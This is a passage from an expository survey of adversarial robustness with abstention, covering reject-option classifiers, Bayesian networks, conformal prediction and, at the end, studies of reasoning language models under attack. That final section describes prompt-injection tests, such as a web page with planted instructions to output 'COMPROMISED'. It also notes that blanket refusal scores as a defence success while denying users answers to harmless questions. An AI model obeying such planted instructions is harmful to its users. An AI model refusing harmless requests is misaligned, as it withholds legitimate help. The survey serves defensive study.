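share of clean inputs without a correct answer = F(γ),

error rate under attack ≤ F(r − γ).

The choice of γ therefore involves the trade-off described by Al Makdah and colleagues, who also found it in numerical tests on MNIST.

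The second method of Laidlaw and Feizi, called CARL, lets the network learn where to abstain. The network gets an extra output for abstaining. In training, it has to label clean images correctly, but on attacked images it may either give the correct label or abstain. One version of the penalty on attacked images is

−log(probability of the correct label + probability of abstaining).

The designer chooses how much weight this penalty gets. The results on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, with three of the eight CARL networks, were:

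| Network | Clean: correct | Clean: abstains | Clean: wrong | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Baseline, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Baseline, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, rarely abstaining | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| CARL, in between | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| CARL, often abstaining | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

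Both methods had to abstain on almost half of all clean images to bring their error rates under attack down to about 12%. CARL classifies more clean images correctly at similar abstention rates, but its error rate under attack looks no better.

The comparison isn't quite fair to CARL, though, because Laidlaw and Feizi ran one attack against the baseline and six against CARL, and counted an error if any of the six worked. For the CARL network in the middle, the most successful single attack caused errors on 30.1% of images, and all six together on 35.8%. More attacks might have raised the baseline's numbers too.

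Chen and colleagues did not measure forced abstention, but we can estimate it for their baseline, a TRADES network, from distances to the decision boundary. If a network abstains within γ of the boundary, an attacker who can move an image by r can force an abstention on every image within r + γ of the boundary. Attacks of up to 16/255 reduced the TRADES network's accuracy from 82.1% to 15.2%, so at least 66.9% of images were labelled correctly but lay within 16/255 of a boundary. If the network abstained within 8/255 of a boundary, an attacker with r = 8/255 could make it abstain on all of those images.

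### An extra class with a proof

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter combined an abstain class with certified training in 2021. Bounds on the network's outputs can prove that every altered version of an image within r gets either the correct label or an abstention. This is easier to prove than that the label never changes, so proofs can succeed on more images, but they don't rule out an attacker making the network abstain.

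In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) gave the network several abstain classes. The network may not make full use of these classes if they are simply added, so the researchers changed the training to encourage it to use them all. They report better combinations of clean accuracy and provable robustness than earlier methods.

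Chen and colleagues trained a network with one extra class for abstaining and tested it with attacks, which cannot prove that it is robust. The abstain class was harmless mainly because the network seldom used it. On CIFAR-10 the network abstained on 2.1% of clean images and withstood attacks of up to 8/255 on 46.7%, slightly less than the TRADES network without a reject option. On MNIST it never abstained on a clean digit. The attacks also made the network abstain on hardly any images besides those on which it already failed.

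### Charging more for small changes

If an attacker has barely altered an image, the network should still be able to answer. If the attacker has altered it heavily, abstaining may be the best anyone can do. In the stratified setting of Chen and colleagues, the cost of an abstention therefore never rises with the size s of the change. One of their cost functions is

(1 − s/r)².

Abstaining on an unaltered image then incurs a loss of 1, the same as an error. The loss for abstaining falls to 0.25 when the change is half the maximum allowed size, and to 0 when it is the maximum size. The attacker picks the change that maximizes the network's loss.

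Their theory describes when a reject option can help. Suppose a two-class classifier makes no errors on natural inputs, which all lie more than 3r/4 from its decision boundary. If it abstains within r/4 of the boundary, no change of up to r/2 can force an abstention, and no change of up to r can cause an error. Without the abstention zone, an attacker could use changes of up to r to cause an error on every input between 3r/4 and r from the boundary.

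Their method, CPR, is close to Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline but uses a narrower margin. On CIFAR-10 it abstains if a short gradient search finds a different label within 0.0055, or about 1.4 colour steps. They attacked it with several methods that aim for wrong labels and several that aim for abstentions. On CIFAR-10 the main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Clean abstention rate | Accuracy when it answers | Withstands 8/255 | Withstands 16/255 |
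|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, always answers | 0% | 82.1% | 48.7% | 15.2% |
| TRADES with confidence threshold | 9.6% | 86.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 93.2% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Extra abstain class | 2.1% | 88.1% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| TRADES with CPR | 9.6% | 86.3% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

The confidence threshold and CPR have the same clean abstention rate on the same kind of network, but CPR prevents many more errors. CPR's results are also modest enough to pass Tramèr's plausibility test for detectors. However, they are now out of date, since the best network on RobustBench reaches 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 without abstaining.

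### What the abstentions cost

When Chen and colleagues tested TRADES with CPR on CIFAR-10, at most 45.9% of images survived both kinds of attack at r = 8/255. On the rest, attacks caused either an error or an abstention.

Most of those images must be vulnerable to forced abstention. To turn a correct answer into a wrong one, the attacker has to cross the decision boundary, and CPR is supposed to abstain near that boundary, so a smaller change should force an abstention. The only exceptions are images that CPR gets wrong without an attack, about 12% of the total. The attacks found by Chen and colleagues therefore imply a forced abstention rate of 42% to 54%, compared with an abstention rate of 9.6% on clean images.

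On MNIST the difference is far greater. At r = 0.3, TRADES alone withstood attacks on 89.3% of digits, and CPR raised this to 95.8%. The figure for CPR fell to 0.4% when Chen and colleagues also counted forced abstentions as failures. CPR abstained on 1.6% of clean digits, and attacks could make it abstain on at least 97%. It used a margin of 0.1, a third of the attacker's radius. Attacks limited to changes of up to 0.06 forced almost no abstentions.

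Whether CPR is worth using depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. If an attacker alters every digit, CPR prevents errors on 6.5% of them but lets the attacker force additional abstentions on 95.4%. It is therefore worth using only if an abstention is less than about 7% as bad as an error. In the earlier hospital example, a referral is 5% as bad as an error, so CPR would be just worth using. On CIFAR-10, it prevents errors on 8.4% of images and adds abstentions on 11.2%, so it is worth using if an abstention is up to about 75% as bad as an error.

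The stratified loss mostly hides this difference, because it penalizes abstentions near the full radius only lightly. If only abstentions after changes of up to a tenth of r count as failures, CPR has a loss of 4.2% on MNIST.

### Bayesian networks

A confidence score from a single network can't show what other networks with equally good training results would have answered. A Bayesian neural network addresses this by keeping a probability distribution over weights and averaging the predictions of many networks drawn from it. Their disagreement is called epistemic uncertainty:

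entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

Entropy is zero if a network assigns all probability to one label and highest if it assigns every label the same probability. If half of the networks assign a picture probability 1 of showing a cat and the other half assign it probability 1 of showing a dog, the average prediction is evenly split and the epistemic uncertainty is high. If every network assigns equal probability to cat and dog, the average is the same, but the epistemic uncertainty is zero because the networks all predict that the picture is ambiguous.

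Unlike the version-space predictor, a Bayesian network abstains only if the disagreement carries enough weight, so it can answer far more often but loses the guarantee.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a Bayesian neural network cannot make confident mistakes if it meets two conditions. First, it must predict the right label with certainty on every training example and on every transformed version that keeps the label, such as a shifted photograph. Second, its uncertainty must be high everywhere outside small balls around these inputs. Inside a ball, the network gives the training example's label because its output changes continuously, and outside the balls its confidence is low.

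A network that ignores the right transformations can cover a whole distribution with a few examples. In the two-sphere problem discussed earlier, a network that ignores rotations needs only one training example from each sphere. But the theorem doesn't specify how large the balls are, so an attacker may be able to force an abstention by moving an input out of its ball with a tiny change. Gal and Smith also note that they didn't prove such a network exists, only that it would have no adversarial examples if it did.

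They came close to the ideal in experiments on a small problem. They trained a network on artificial images of three digits using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate known method for sampling the weights. An attack of size 0.1 changed 14% of its labels, only slightly more than the 10% changed by random noise of that size. The same attack changed 52% of an ordinary network's labels. This sampling method is too slow for networks with more than a few hundred thousand weights. A faster method, which randomly switches off parts of one network, gave wrongly low uncertainty in some regions far from the training data.

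Other early results also looked good. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that Bayesian networks were much more robust than ordinary ones, but the adversarial examples had been made for an ordinary network. An attacker who knew the system would have targeted the Bayesian network itself.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, checked the published code behind several of the positive results and found mistakes in all of it. In one case the attack's gradients had shrunk to zero for numerical reasons, so the attack barely changed the images. Two earlier papers had reported 97% accuracy under attack on MNIST for networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but after Feng and colleagues fixed the code, the accuracy was 2.19%. Smith and Gal had claimed that uncertainty could reveal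 attacked photographs of cats and dogs, but with the errors corrected, the detector did no better than chance.

Feng and colleagues then tested four kinds of Bayesian network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They let each network abstain on its most uncertain images and averaged its accuracy on the rest over all abstention rates. Abstaining at random would score about 50%, and a detector that always rejected the clean images first would score 12.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the networks scored around 20%, so they were more certain about attacked images than clean ones.

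The one exception was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, which scored 60% under the strongest attack. The hope behind the theorem may therefore be partly right for near-exact methods on easy images. But the network classified fewer than 1% of the attacked digits correctly, and the same method scored only 41% on pictures of clothing.

In another test, an attacker could cause abstentions on images they had not altered. Feng and colleagues mixed natural images with foreign ones, such as photographs of house numbers among CIFAR-10 images, and altered only the foreign ones to make the network more certain about them. A system set to abstain on the most uncertain half of its inputs then abstained mostly on the natural images. A fixed threshold would avoid this, because the natural images keep their original uncertainty, but the system would then answer on the foreign images.

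### Spoiling the confidence and leaving the labels

An attacker can also make a reject option useless without changing any predicted labels. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) lowered a network's confidence where it was right and raised it where it was wrong. Monitoring only the network's accuracy would not reveal such an attack.

The measure of damage is the network's error rate on its most confident share of images, averaged over all sizes of that share. For ResNet50, an ImageNet network, the attack raised this average from 7.0% to 43.7% at a radius of 0.005, slightly more than one colour step, while accuracy stayed at exactly 76.01%. The attacker didn't know ResNet50's weights and used ten similar networks instead. An attacker with full knowledge of another network, EfficientNet, could make nearly all of the network's 20% most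 confident answers wrong.

SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain, did no better. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, answered 77.8% of images and got 0.67% of those wrong. Under attack at the same radius, it still answered 77.8% but got 8.29% of those wrong. The network mislabelled 6.46% of all images, so its error rate on answered images could not have exceeded 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%. The attack had made it answer almost every image it mislabelled and abstain instead on images it would have labelled correctly.

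Averaging five networks reduced the damage, but adversarial training gave no significant protection. The attacker's main obstacle is that they need to know which answers are right, though a second accurate network can often provide this information. Some attackers don't need it. For example, someone who wants a lender to fail can raise the confidence of every approval.

### Answer sets that grow

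Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. The network gives each label a score for how badly it fits the input. Engineers choose a threshold t so that the true label scores at most t on, say, 90% of held-out examples. For a new input, the system returns every label with a score of at most t. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, the set contains the true label about 90% of the time.

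Some predictors output the set of all labels whose scores fall below a threshold t. They answer when the set contains one label and abstain when it contains every label. An attacker can raise the true label's score above t, so that the set excludes it, or lower the scores of wrong labels below t, so that the set becomes too large to be useful.

Suppose that no change within r can move any score by more than c. Raising the threshold from t to t + c then restores the 90% guarantee under attack, because a true label that scored at most t on the clean input still scores at most t + c after the attack. But the higher threshold also makes it easier for an attacker to force large sets. The attacker could previously add only labels that scored at most t + c on the clean input, and that limit is now t + 2c.

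For example, let t be 0.7 and c be 0.1, and suppose a clean chest scan has scores of 0.2 for "healthy", 0.85 for "pneumonia" and 0.95 for "tumour". The ordinary threshold of 0.7 and the raised threshold of 0.8 both give the single answer "healthy". If an attacker lowers the pneumonia score to 0.75, the robust system returns two diagnoses, while the ordinary one still returns one. As with certificates and their limit of 2r, an engineer can bound the damage without running an attack. The share of attacked inputs that get more than one label is at most the share of natural inputs with at least two labels scoring t + 2c or less.

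### Language models that reason for longer

Language models can also decline to answer, and many now reason at length before responding. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether more reasoning makes attacks fail. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which are now several generations old, and did not train them against the attacks.

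In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while the attacker controlled a passage it was supposed to ignore. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct result plus 1, or seven times the correct result. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". In many of these tests, attack success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although in some it rose at first. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that it rose because a model needs a minimum of reasoning even to follow the attacker's instructions.

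More reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were vague. For requests that might violate a safety policy, attackers often found wordings that the model could answer without clearly violating the policy, and their success rate did not always fall as the model reasoned longer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, whom more time to think can help apply a clear law but not fix a law with loopholes.

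They also tested a version of o1 that can process images. Some images were unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and others had small changes made to fool Google's Bard chatbot. Longer reasoning lowered attack success on the altered images. But because the changes targeted Bard, the result is weak evidence about attackers who design changes for the model under test. Early tests of detectors had a similar limitation, since the attackers didn't know about the detectors.

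Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the benefit for smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. But when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, probably because a longer text has more places for harmful content to appear, even if the final answer is safe.

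*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. In its experiments, extra reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, for instance through adversarial training. Longer reasoning would then complement such training rather than replace it.

These success rates also leave out forced abstention. Zaremba and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model does what the attacker wanted, so a refusal counts as a success for the defence even if the user asked a harmless question. In the browsing test, a model that refused to read any page with suspicious instructions would score perfectly, but anyone able to edit a web page could stop the model from answering questions about it.
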